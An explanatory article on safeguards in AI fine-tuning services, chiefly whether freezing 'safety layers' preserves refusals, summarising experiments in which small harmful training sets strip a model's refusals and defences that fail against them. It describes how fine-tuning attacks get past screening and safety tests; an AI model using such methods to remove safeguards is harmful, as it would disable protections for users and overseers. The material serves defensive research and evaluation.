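# Safeguards in fine-tuning services: frozen safety layers, sample-size thresholds and safety tests after training

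## How fine-tuning services work and how training can weaken refusals

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing AI model on a smaller set of examples chosen for a particular purpose. Developers first train a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on an enormous body of text. They then train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The model's tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, along with everything else it has learned, and not in a separate component. Fine-tuning adjusts those same weights again.

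In a fine-tuning service, the provider keeps the model's weights. The customer sends examples, usually through an API (a way for one program to call another), and gets access to a customised model. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), named OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as companies that offered such customisation or had announced it. OpenAI has since begun to wind down its service, but its documentation still describes the steps well.

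Because the training happens on the provider's machines, the provider can add safeguards. It can prevent training from changing the layers responsible for refusals (layer freezing). It can reject very small training sets or send them for review (a minimum-sample threshold). It can also run safety tests on every customised model before the customer may use it (post-fine-tune evaluation).

### One job from upload to use

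A job, meaning one customer training run, starts with a file of examples. According to OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, each line should contain one example, made up of a prompt and the answer the customer wants. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples and recommends starting with 50 good ones. A minimum-sample threshold applies at this point, before training begins.

The customer also chooses a base model and a training method. For a supervised job, OpenAI lists three settings, which the customer can leave on automatic: the number of epochs (full passes through the data), the batch size (how many examples go into each change of the weights), and the learning-rate multiplier (which scales the size of each change).

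The provider then screens the file, which means checking the training data automatically. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes this check on its Azure cloud. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity, the job fails, and the customer isn't charged and gets a message listing the categories of harm. Since providers already screen files, any further safeguard should be judged by how much it adds to screening.

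A language model is a stack of layers, each feeding its output to the next. In layer freezing, the provider keeps chosen layers unchanged during training and updates only the others. None of the three settings lets the customer choose which layers to freeze. At the end of each epoch, OpenAI saves a checkpoint, a working copy of the model at that point, and it keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs.

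After fine-tuning, OpenAI tests the model in a range of harm categories. If too many answers in any category fail, it blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which categories failed. Microsoft runs a similar test by simulating conversations with the model. Its customers cannot change the thresholds, and it stores only whether the model is deployable. Checkpoints saved during training need the same testing, because customers can use them like finished models. When a customer pauses a job on Azure, Microsoft makes the resulting checkpoint deployable only after a safety evaluation.

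A model that passes the provider's safety tests gets an identifier, and the customer sends it requests as they would any of the provider's other models. The customer can see the training file, the settings, the job's progress, the test result and the model's answers, but never the weights. An honest customer who wants to know whether the model still refuses harmful requests therefore has to send it some or trust the provider's test result. OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

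### What the training changes

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model will give the answers in the file. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as a minimisation over the weight update Δθ:

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here θ is the weights before fine-tuning. For each example i, sᵢ is the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), uᵢ is the user's message and aᵢ is the wanted answer. The sum falls as the wanted answers become more probable. No term rewards the model for still refusing what it refused before, so whether it does depends on the side effects of the weight update.

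In full-weight training every number in θ may change. That is costly for a provider with many customers, who would each need a complete copy of the model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. The weights of a language model come in large matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W as it is and adds a correction:

W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together make up the LoRA adapter. B starts at zero, so BA is also zero and the customised model starts out identical to the original.

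If W is a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the size Hu and colleagues give for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, it holds about 151 million numbers. With r = 4, A and B together hold only 98,304, or one for every 1,536 in W. Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices at this rank, which reduced the file stored for each customised model from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Providers also like adapters because one server can hold a single base model with many customers' adapters and answer requests for all of them together, as Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* explains. In the company's experiments, LoRA learned as well as full-weight training on small and medium-sized datasets when it was set up correctly. Microsoft uses LoRA in its Foundry service, according to its guide *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

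LoRA does not by itself protect refusal, even though it never changes W. The model computes with W + BA, so an adapter can alter a layer's output just as a change to W can. A provider that wants to freeze a layer therefore has to keep adapters out of it too. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two kinds of training leave weight matrices with very different structure, so a defence that works under full-weight training still needs to be tested under LoRA.

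### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

The debate about fine-tuning services began with experiments by Qi and colleagues in October 2023. They trained two models on sets of 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The first was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could access only through the company's fine-tuning API. At the time, the API let users set only the number of epochs. The second was Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights Meta had published, and they trained all of those weights.

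To measure the damage, they wrote 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit, and made sure none appeared in the training data. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The harmful rate is generally the fraction of harmful test requests that a model is willing to answer. Here it was the fraction of answers that scored 5.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmful rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmful rate before and after |
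|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (ordinary instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (ordinary instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (questions about images) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Training on 10 examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service and took five updates to the weights for Llama-2. The harmful behaviour also spread well beyond the training data, since the test requests were not in it. Henderson and colleagues infer that such training removes the refusals that had covered existing bad behaviour, rather than adding new bad behaviour. GPT-3.5 Turbo largely kept its other abilities. After training on 100 harmful examples, its score on MT-Bench, a 10-point test of general ability, fell from 8.00 to 7.46.

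Using LoRA instead of full-weight training made little difference. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2's harmful rate was 80.6 percent with LoRA and 80.0 percent with full-weight training. After training on Alpaca, the rates were 25.2 percent and 16.1 percent, but the two runs used different settings, so these results cannot be used to rank the methods.

The lower rows of the table are in some ways more awkward for a provider, because those customers would have done nothing wrong. The loss is smaller there but still clear. The published Alpaca and Dolly datasets might do less damage than the table shows, because Qi and colleagues first removed safety-related examples from both to imitate a customer who takes no precautions. The size of the loss also depends on the measure. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, with a keyword search instead of GPT-4 as judge, Llama-2's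 rate after training on Alpaca was only 5.2 percent. Training settings matter too. With a higher learning rate and a smaller batch, training on the same dataset raised Llama-2's rate to 46.4 percent on the original test.

Henderson and colleagues concluded from these results that a fine-tuning API brings the risk of a closed model close to that of an open one, and that no safeguard available in January 2024 could guarantee otherwise. The models are now old and providers have since changed their checks, so current evidence on each safeguard has to come from later work, which the following sections cover. A very small fine-tuning job can still undo extensive safety training, as it could in 2023.

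### Three kinds of customer

The table mixes customers with quite different aims, and a safeguard can serve some of them well and fail against others.

Henderson and colleagues imagine a company that customises a model for a school app with harmless data and does not realise that the training has also removed safety measures. A warning or a failed safety test helps this customer, who wants the refusals back and will act on the result.

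Another customer has harmful examples in the training file without knowing it. OpenAI's guide suggests drawing training examples from historical and logged data, and a few thousand logged conversations may well include some in which a user asked for something dangerous and the model provided it. File screening suits this case because nobody has disguised the harmful examples and the customer will be glad to have them pointed out.

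Unlike the first two customers, a customer who means harm can adapt to the safeguard. Qi and colleagues found that someone who prepares for a check on the training data or the finished model can get past it. An experiment that uses only ordinary or openly harmful datasets measures how a safeguard performs for the first two customers, but leaves its performance against the hostile one largely untested.

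### A hypothetical service

A safeguard's value also depends on how many honest customers it turns away. Suppose a service runs 10,000 fine-tuning jobs a month. Of these, 20 are harmful, meaning that without a safeguard each would produce a model that answers most harmful requests, and the other 9,980 are harmless. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the partial weakening of refusals that ordinary data can cause.

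The detection rate of a check is the fraction of harmful jobs that it flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless jobs that it wrongly flags. Precision is the fraction of flagged jobs that really are harmful. If a check flags 18 of the 20 harmful jobs, its detection rate is 90 percent, and its precision then depends on the false positive rate:

| False positive rate | Harmless jobs flagged | Harmful jobs flagged | Precision |
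|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 499 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 1% | about 100 | 18 | 15% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 18 | 64% |

If 20 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are harmful and a check has a false positive rate of 1 percent, more than five in six of its flags fall on harmless jobs, because there are so many more of those. Detecting all 20 harmful jobs would raise precision, the share of flags that are correct, only from 15 to 17 percent. A different mix of customers would make a larger difference. If 200 of the 10,000 jobs were harmful and the detection and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would be 65 percent.

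Whether a precision of 15 percent is a serious problem depends on what the provider does with flagged jobs. A small team could review some 118 flags a month, or about four a day, by hand. Automatic blocking would stop 18 harmful jobs a month but also turn away about 100 honest customers.

The detection rate can also mislead. Suppose 15 of the 20 harmful jobs come from customers with contaminated files and five come from customers who mean harm. A check that flags all 15 and none of the five has a detection rate of 75 percent, but every customer who means harm still gets a working model.

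## The case for freezing the layers that carry refusal

A provider that screens files or runs a safety test has to judge each job, and it will sometimes turn away an honest customer. It can freeze layers on every job without making that judgement. If freezing works, the company with the school app and the customer who means harm both get a model that still refuses harmful requests.

Freezing can only help if refusal depends on a limited part of the model. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) argue that it does in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. They studied four small chat models: Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat, Google's gemma-2b-it and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct. In each, they found a contiguous band of middle layers where the model begins to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. They call these the safety layers and propose freezing them while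 training the rest of the model. Other researchers had tried freezing scattered single neurons, but this did not preserve refusal.

### Where harmful and ordinary requests diverge

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer updates these vectors. The model then chooses the next token using only the vector at the last position.

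Li and colleagues put every request into the same template, which ends with a colon. The vector for that colon is therefore identical for every request before the first layer. By the final layer, it leads to a refusal for one request and an answer for another, so the model must start to treat them differently somewhere in between.

To find out where, they took 100 ordinary questions and 100 harmful ones and drew random pairs, 500 of each kind: two ordinary questions, two harmful questions, or one of each. For every pair they compared the two last-position vectors after each layer. Two ordinary questions also drift apart, because they are about different things. What matters is how much further apart a mixed pair drifts, which they measured as an angle. For layer k:

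gap(k) = average of [ ∠(vₙ, vₘ) − ∠(vₙ, vₙ′) ]

Here vₙ and vₙ′ are the vectors of two ordinary questions after layer k, and vₘ is the vector of a harmful one. The gap is close to zero in the first few layers, opens at some middle layer, then widens quickly and levels off. The vectors of harmful questions stay close to each other throughout, which fits these models' habit of starting refusals with the same few phrases.

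Li and colleagues tested whether the gap merely reflects similar wording among the harmful questions by repeating the measurement on pretrained versions of the models, which have had no safety training. They could test only three of the four models because Microsoft had not released a pretrained Phi-3. On the same questions, none of the three had a noticeable gap at any layer. Li and colleagues conclude that safety training creates the gap. The evidence falls a little short of showing this, because the chat versions had also learned to follow instructions, and the experiment included no model that had learned to follow instructions without learning to refuse.

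### Locating the band in Llama-2

The angle gap gives only a rough range of layers. To find the edges, Li and colleagues make some layers slightly stronger and watch what happens to refusals. This works because each layer adds its own contribution to the vector it receives:

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + ATTNᵢ(hᵢ) + FFNᵢ(ATTNᵢ(hᵢ) + hᵢ)

Layer i takes in the vector hᵢ. Its attention part (ATTN) brings in information from earlier tokens, and its feed-forward part (FFN) processes the result. Multiplying the layer's weights by a factor α slightly above 1 increases the layer's influence on the answer, and a factor below 1 reduces it. In Llama-3, multiplying the weights of layers 7–12 by 1.2 reduced the number of harmful questions the model answered from 29 to 9.

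That count is too coarse to show where the range of layers begins or ends. When they scaled layers 6–12 instead, the model again answered 9. Safety training also makes chat models refuse some harmless questions that sound alarming, like "How to kill time?", so they put together 721 such questions and counted the refusals. If a newly included layer matters for refusal, strengthening it should raise the count. Otherwise, including it dilutes the effect of the layers that do matter, and the count falls. Each trial takes little compute, since the first four to eight tokens of an answer are enough to recognise a refusal.

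Llama-2-7b-chat has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31. Without any scaling, it refuses 169 of the 721 questions. With the scaling factor α set to 1.15, Li and colleagues first fixed the lower edge of the scaled range at layer 9 and varied the upper edge. They then fixed the upper edge at the best value, layer 14, and varied the lower edge.

| Layers scaled, moving the upper edge | Refusals | Layers scaled, moving the lower edge | Refusals |
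|---|---|---|---|
| 9–12 | 187 | 8–14 | 263 |
| 9–13 | 227 | 7–14 | 268 |
| **9–14** | **237** | **6–14** | **297** |
| 9–15 | 218 | 5–14 | 189 |
| 9–16 | 219 | 4–14 | 202 |

The safety layers of Llama-2 are therefore layers 6–14, nine of the 32. The lower boundary is clearer than the upper one, since adding layer 5 to the range reduces refusals by 108, while adding layer 15 reduces them by only 19.

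The scaling factor α can be too close to 1 or too far from it. At 1.05, Llama-2's refusal count stayed between 183 and 187 as the upper edge changed. At 1.5, Llama-3 answered "How to kill time?" with repetitive nonsense about making a smile. Li and colleagues therefore move α away from 1 in steps of 0.05 until the counts vary enough to compare, with a standard deviation of about 15 to 20 refusals.

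The same procedure gave layers 6–12 for Llama-3, 6–11 for gemma (which has only 18 layers) and 11–15 for Phi-3. For Phi-3, weakening layers to find the fewest refusals and strengthening them to find the most identified the same five layers. Other edges are less certain. In gemma, bands starting at layers 6 and 5 produced nearly the same number of refusals, 407 and 404. The search also moves one edge at a time, so it doesn't compare every possible band.

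The meaning of "safety layers" varies between papers. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, by Zhao, Li and colleagues, uses the term in a different sense and identifies different layers.

### Training around the frozen band

Li and colleagues call their method Safely Partial-Parameter Fine-Tuning, or SPPFT. The training objective is the same as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with one constraint on the weight update:

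Δθₖ = 0 for every layer k in the safety layers

For Llama-2, this means training layers 0–5 and 15–31 on the customer's examples and leaving layers 6–14 unchanged. The provider locates the frozen band once for each base model and can then use it for every job. Customers upload the same files and choose the same settings as before. Training also takes slightly less computation because there are fewer weights to update.

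A service that uses LoRA would add adapters only to the 23 Llama-2 layers outside the frozen band. A provider such as Microsoft would need this LoRA version, but Li and colleagues tested only full-parameter training.

The researchers expect customers to lose little from freezing the safety layers because the layers after them contribute most to producing a good answer. In the early layers, the models attend mainly to words such as "how" and "the". In the safety layers, attention shifts towards words that carry the meaning of the request, and in later layers it settles on the most important phrases.

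A transplant experiment supports this picture. Li and colleagues copied layers 16–31 of the Llama-3 chat model into the pretrained Llama-3 and asked the resulting model 100 harmful questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the answers for coherence and detail on a scale of 1 to 5. The average rose from 1.88 to 3.19, and the model showed no tendency to refuse. Copying the first half of the chat model instead raised the average only to 2.03. The later layers therefore improve the answers without transferring refusal. The grades measure only the quality of the answers, not whether copying the first half transfers refusal.

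Li and colleagues propose freezing the safety layers in a service that already screens customers' files. The provider's filter blocks openly harmful examples, and SPPFT deals with data that pass the filter but still weaken refusals. They assume that the customer cannot bypass the filter, cannot change the weights directly and does not know where the safety layers are. Hosted services prevent direct changes to the weights by design. Someone who downloads an open model can unfreeze the layers, so in that case SPPFT protects only users who want to keep the refusals.

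Locating these layers may also help providers screen training data. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses a model's safety-sensitive layers to find harmless-looking training examples that would weaken its refusals, so that the provider can remove them before fine-tuning.

### Harmful rates with and without freezing

To test SPPFT, Li and colleagues trained each of the four models for three epochs, once with the safety layers frozen and once with all weights trainable. Most of the data came from a public set of finance questions and general conversation. The ordinary training set had 1,000 examples. They also built implicit and backdoor datasets, which contain no openly harmful requests but still make the model comply too readily.

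The harmful rate is the share of harmful questions from AdvBench that the model was willing to answer. Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the worst score, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. The last two columns of the table come from data in which every example was biased towards compliance.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary data, full fine-tuning | Ordinary data, SPPFT | Compliance-biased data, full fine-tuning | Compliance-biased data, SPPFT |
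|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.8% | 44.4% | 9.6% | 42.7% | 6.2% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 1.3% | 10.6% | 2.9% | 58.9% | 6.7% |
| gemma-2b-it | 3.3% | 18.3% | 5.6% | 54.0% | 6.3% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.8% | 40.0% | 7.1% | 87.7% | 3.3% |

With ordinary data, the harmful rate rose by an average of 3.5 percentage points under SPPFT, which freezes the safety layers, and 25.5 points under full fine-tuning. With the compliance-biased data, the average rises were 2.8 and 58.0 points. A separate set of 1,500 backdoor examples and 1,500 ordinary ones gave a similar result, with a rise of about 4 points with the safety layers frozen and about 58 without. The average rise under SPPFT was similar, at 3.7 points, when the backdoor data came from a general instruction set instead.

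These effects are large and appear in models from three companies. They would matter a good deal for a customer with harmless data. After training on 1,000 ordinary examples, the Phi-3 model answered 40% of harmful questions when all its weights could change, and about 7% when five layers were frozen.

Freezing the safety layers also reduced the damage from preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Li and colleagues reversed the usual labels so that the harmful answer was marked as better. Harmful rates after training ranged from 26.5 to 41.6 percent with all weights free and from 10.8 to 16.4 percent with the safety layers frozen. Freezing helped all four models, though it left more damage than in the supervised tests above.

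Freezing would be of little use if it stopped customers' models from learning. Li and colleagues checked this on 500 examples kept out of the training data, using Rouge-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely an answer overlaps with a reference answer. They also ran MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. These are the results for ordinary data:

| Model | Rouge-L before | Rouge-L, full fine-tuning | Rouge-L, SPPFT | MMLU before | MMLU, full fine-tuning | MMLU, SPPFT |
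|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.307 | 0.277 | 0.285 | 0.655 | 0.649 | 0.654 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.322 | 0.248 | 0.254 | 0.458 | 0.458 | 0.470 |
| gemma-2b-it | 0.270 | 0.232 | 0.240 | 0.378 | 0.389 | 0.384 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 0.317 | 0.318 | 0.322 | 0.686 | 0.671 | 0.678 |

SPPFT scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on Rouge-L for every model, including with the compliance-biased data. The two methods' MMLU scores never differed by more than 0.012. Their scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well a model follows instructions, were within half a point of each other.

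This shows that freezing does no extra harm to the model's abilities, but it is a weak test of whether customers would lose anything. Three of the four models had a lower Rouge-L score after ordinary fine-tuning than before it, whichever method was used. Training had taught them little that this score could measure, so freezing had little learning to interfere with. A customer who needs the model to learn a new skill, such as writing in a rare programming language, might see a difference that these tests could not detect.

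### Freezing other layers instead

SPPFT trains fewer weights than full fine-tuning, and that alone might explain why it does less damage. To rule this out, Li and colleagues froze the layers on either side of the band and left the safety layers free. These are the harmful rates after training on ordinary data, with the results from the earlier table for comparison:

| Model | Nothing frozen | Layers before the band frozen | Layers after the band frozen | Safety layers frozen |
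|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 44.4% | 59.4% | 37.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.6% | 33.7% | 13.7% | 2.9% |
| gemma-2b-it | 18.3% | 19.4% | 19.8% | 5.6% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 40.0% | 34.0% | 35.1% | 7.1% |

This control is the best evidence that the location of the frozen layers matters. In Llama-2, freezing the nine safety layers left a harmful rate of 2.9 percent, while freezing the 17 layers after them left 13.7 percent. In Phi-3, freezing 16 later layers helped far less than freezing five in the middle. In both Llama models, freezing the early layers gave much worse results than full fine-tuning.

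With implicit attack data, freezing the wrong layers left harmful response rates between 33.7 and 71.0 percent. Li and colleagues also found that freezing only some of the safety layers helped, though less than freezing all of them. A provider that is slightly wrong about where the safety layers begin or end should therefore still get some protection.

### Harmful examples in the training file

Neither the ordinary nor the compliance-biased data contained openly harmful requests. Li and colleagues therefore ran another test on Llama-2 and Phi-3, adding 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. They call the ratio of harmful to ordinary examples p, so p was 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2. The figures in brackets are average harmfulness scores from GPT-4, on a scale of 1 to 5.

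| Model | Harmful examples added | Full fine-tuning | SPPFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 50 (p = 0.05) | 26.0% (1.88) | 7.9% (1.25) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 100 (p = 0.1) | 53.7% (2.97) | 25.6% (1.86) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 200 (p = 0.2) | 93.5% (4.53) | 68.3% (3.61) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 50 (p = 0.05) | 59.4% (3.23) | 8.1% (1.29) |
| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 100 (p = 0.1) | 90.7% (4.45) | 23.3% (1.74) |
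| Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct | 200 (p = 0.2) | 98.8% (4.89) | 78.8% (3.88) |

SPPFT did better than full fine-tuning in every comparison, and also better than Lisa, a rival training-time defence. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of the method's strength. The results with 50 harmful examples support that reading, but the protection weakened as the number of harmful examples rose. Compared with full fine-tuning, freezing cut Llama-2's harmful rate by 70 percent with 50 harmful examples, 52 percent with 100 and only 27 percent with 200. For Phi-3 the reductions were 86, 74 and 20 percent. With 200 harmful examples, both models answered more than two-thirds of the harmful questions even though their safety layers had not changed.

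A likely explanation is that freezing fixes only the weights of the safety layers. Training can still change the earlier layers, which alters the input to the safety layers, and the later layers, which can stop using their output. A few harmful examples may not be enough to cause large changes of this kind, but 200 may be. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiment also used a low learning rate of 0.00001, which is one-thirtieth of the rate used for Llama-2 and one-sixtieth of the rate used for Phi-3 in the other supervised tests. Both methods were trained at this low rate, so the comparison between them is fair, but a customer who can raise the rate might do more damage with the same file.

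The results support freezing combined with file screening more strongly than freezing alone. Suppose a customer's logs contain 1,000 ordinary conversations and 200 harmful ones, and screening removes 150 of the harmful ones. If the remaining 50 are no worse than those removed, the table suggests a harmful rate of about 8 percent for a Llama-2 model with frozen safety layers. The rate would be about 68 percent with freezing but no screening, and about 26 percent with screening but no freezing.

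That calculation applies better to a customer with a contaminated file than to one who means harm. Li and colleagues also included 1,000 ordinary examples in every run. They did not test SPPFT on a short file of only harmful examples, the kind of file Qi and colleagues used.

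## Whether freezing the located layers preserves refusal

Layer freezing assumes that the layers where a model begins to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones are also the layers to protect. But changes to other layers might still remove refusal, so a provider that knows where a model computes refusal might not know which layers to freeze.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, ran into this problem with single weights, which they call neurons. They scored each weight w in Llama-2-7b-chat by its importance for refusing:

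importance(w) = average of | w · ∂L/∂w |

L is the model's loss on a set of refusals, so the score estimates how much that loss would change if w were zero. They scored the weights on ordinary answers in the same way and selected the ones that mattered for refusing but not for much else, which made up less than 3 percent of the weights. Removing them raised the share of harmful requests the model complied with from zero to over 90 percent, while the model kept most of its general ability.

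This method located refusal very well but did not work well as a guide to defending it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the rest on 10, 50 or 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests that the model then answered without any refusal phrase.

| Weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
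| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Wei and colleagues judged the defence effective only with 10 training examples and more than half of the weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen weights, which is easy when so few weights carry refusal, but they did not examine the trained models to check. The damage is also surprisingly large for ordinary data. Qi and colleagues measured only 5.2 percent on the same kind of test after training this model on Alpaca, so the two experiments must have differed in more than the number of examples.

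Scattered neurons may simply be the wrong weights to freeze, so the failure of neuron freezing doesn't show that layer freezing fails. Li and colleagues compared the two methods, freezing as large a share of weights in neurons as SPPFT freezes in layers. After training on ordinary data, their four models answered an average of 28.1 percent of harmful questions with neurons frozen, 28.3 percent with nothing frozen and 6.3 percent with the safety layers frozen.

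Research on editing single facts in language models gave another reason for doubt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that the layers that appeared to carry a fact were a poor guide to where an edit would change it most successfully. An edit at one layer could also override information carried at another. Both findings could also hold for refusal.

### Finding the depth at which a damaged model recovers

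Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether freezing the located layers preserves refusal in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. They used six models from four families: Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu 3 (which is built on it), two sizes of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-1.5-9B. They trained each on 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 harmful examples and ran every condition three times with different random choices.

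To find the damage, they used activation patching. They ran the original and the damaged model side by side on the same request. At one chosen layer, they replaced the damaged model's vectors with the original's, both for the request and for each new token of the answer. The damaged model's remaining layers then ran as usual. If the damaged model now refuses, its higher layers can still turn an undamaged input into a refusal, so the damage that matters probably lies at or below the patched layer.

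Llama-3.1-8B refused 92 to 96 percent of harmful requests before training and none after training on 100 harmful examples. Patching layer 12 brought back at most 5 percent, compared with 77 to 91 percent for layer 15 and 90 to 93 percent for layer 18. Lee and colleagues define the transition depth as the shallowest measured layer where patching restores at least half of what it restores at the last layer. For Llama, that is layer 15 in these runs and about layer 17 in a separate set. In the other models, it ranges from just under halfway through the layers in Tulu 3 to about four-fifths of the way in Yi.

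Patching is unlikely to cause refusals merely by disrupting the model. In a control that inserted vectors from a harmless request, the damaged Llama refused at most 10 percent of the time, whichever layer was patched.

The damaged models' vectors also still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's vectors and applied it unchanged to the damaged version. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the scores ranged from 0.75 to 0.995 across the six models. Some of this separation reflects wording, since a classifier that used only which words a request contained scored about 0.84.

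Pretrained models with no safety training scored 0.91 to 0.94 on this test, almost as high as the 0.95 to 0.98 of their safety-trained versions. This complicates the conclusion of Li and colleagues that safety training creates the gap between harmful and ordinary requests. Both measurements can be right, because a trained classifier can detect differences that a comparison of average angles misses. But if a model can distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones without refusing them, freezing the layers that make the distinction may not be enough to preserve refusal.

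### Freezing up to the transition depth

The patching results suggest a defence: freezing every layer up to the transition depth. Lee and colleagues did this for all six models and trained them again on 100 harmful examples. They froze the first 18 of Llama's 32 layers (layers 0–17) and 40 of Yi's 48.

Freezing the located layers did not preserve refusal in any of the models. They refused 91 to 100 percent of harmful requests before training and only 0 to 3 percent after it, about as few as with nothing frozen. As a control, Lee and colleagues froze the same number of layers at the other end of each model, and refusal was again close to zero. LoRA did not cause the failure, because full-weight training of Llama with the located layers frozen also left refusal at 0 to 1 percent.

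Lee and colleagues describe their attacker as knowing which layers are frozen. That knowledge makes no difference in these runs, because training changes whichever layers remain free. A customer of a hosted service could upload the same file without knowing that any layers are frozen. A provider would therefore gain little by keeping the frozen layers secret, although Li and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know which they are.

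To see what had happened inside the models, Lee and colleagues repeated the patching on Llama with more and more layers frozen.

| Layers frozen in Llama-3.1-8B | Transition depth after 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|
| None | 15 in all three runs |
| 0–5 | 15 in all three runs |
| 0–11 | 15 or 18 |
| 0–17 | 27 or 28 |
| 0–23 | 29 or 30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or higher |

The damage stayed around layer 15 as long as the layers there could still change. When they were frozen, it moved up by about 12 layers. Freezing more layers reduced the total change to the weights but increased the average change to each unfrozen matrix, to 1.57 times the average in unrestricted training.

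Part of this shift is inevitable because the original and trained models are identical below the frozen boundary, so patching there cannot restore anything. That doesn't explain why the transition on Llama moved ten layers past the boundary. On the other five models, the transition was two to nine layers above the boundary, but Lee and colleagues tested only one boundary on each. The evidence that damage relocates is therefore strongest for Llama.

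They also ran the patching in reverse, inserting vectors from the damaged, partly frozen Llama into the original. Doing this at layers 28, 30 and 31 eliminated refusal, whereas vectors from a harmlessly fine-tuned Llama left the refusal rate at 70 to 85 percent. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) provides separate evidence that the late layers matter. In the same model, words such as "sorry" become likely next tokens in the later layers, and harmful fine-tuning replaces them with agreeable or code-related ones.

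Freezing even more of the model, so that only the last one or two layers could change, helped in only some cases. Four of the six models still lost nearly all their refusals, while the two OLMo models kept between 33 and 96 percent. A provider might accept such a tight restriction for some customers, but it would have to test on each base model whether this preserves refusals and whether so few layers can learn what the customer needs.

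Training only the first four layers also undermined refusal. The refusal rate fell to between 0 and 32 percent on all six models, and most answers were unsafe. This weakens the case for SPPFT, because it freezes bands in the middle of the model and leaves the early layers trainable.

Locating the layers that affect refusal can still be useful for other purposes, such as choosing which layers to repair after fine-tuning. *SLDR* (2026) chooses them by measuring whether strengthening each layer makes a model refuse more or less often.

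### Fewer unsafe answers, but no more refusals

At 100 harmful examples, freezing looks useless by the refusal counts but better by a second measure. Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it was fluent and contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the start. They also used Llama Guard, Meta's content classifier, to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The last two columns show how many of each model's 300 answers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard.

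| Model | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe answers, located layers frozen | Safe non-refusals, nothing frozen | Safe non-refusals, located layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94–98% | 89–92% | 12 | 27 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 89–94% | 53–74% | 18 | 96 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 84–94% | 49–72% | 33 | 114 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 89–95% | 23–63% | 24 | 161 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92–98% | 65–84% | 14 | 74 |
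| Yi-1.5-9B | 87–96% | 70–86% | 30 | 63 |

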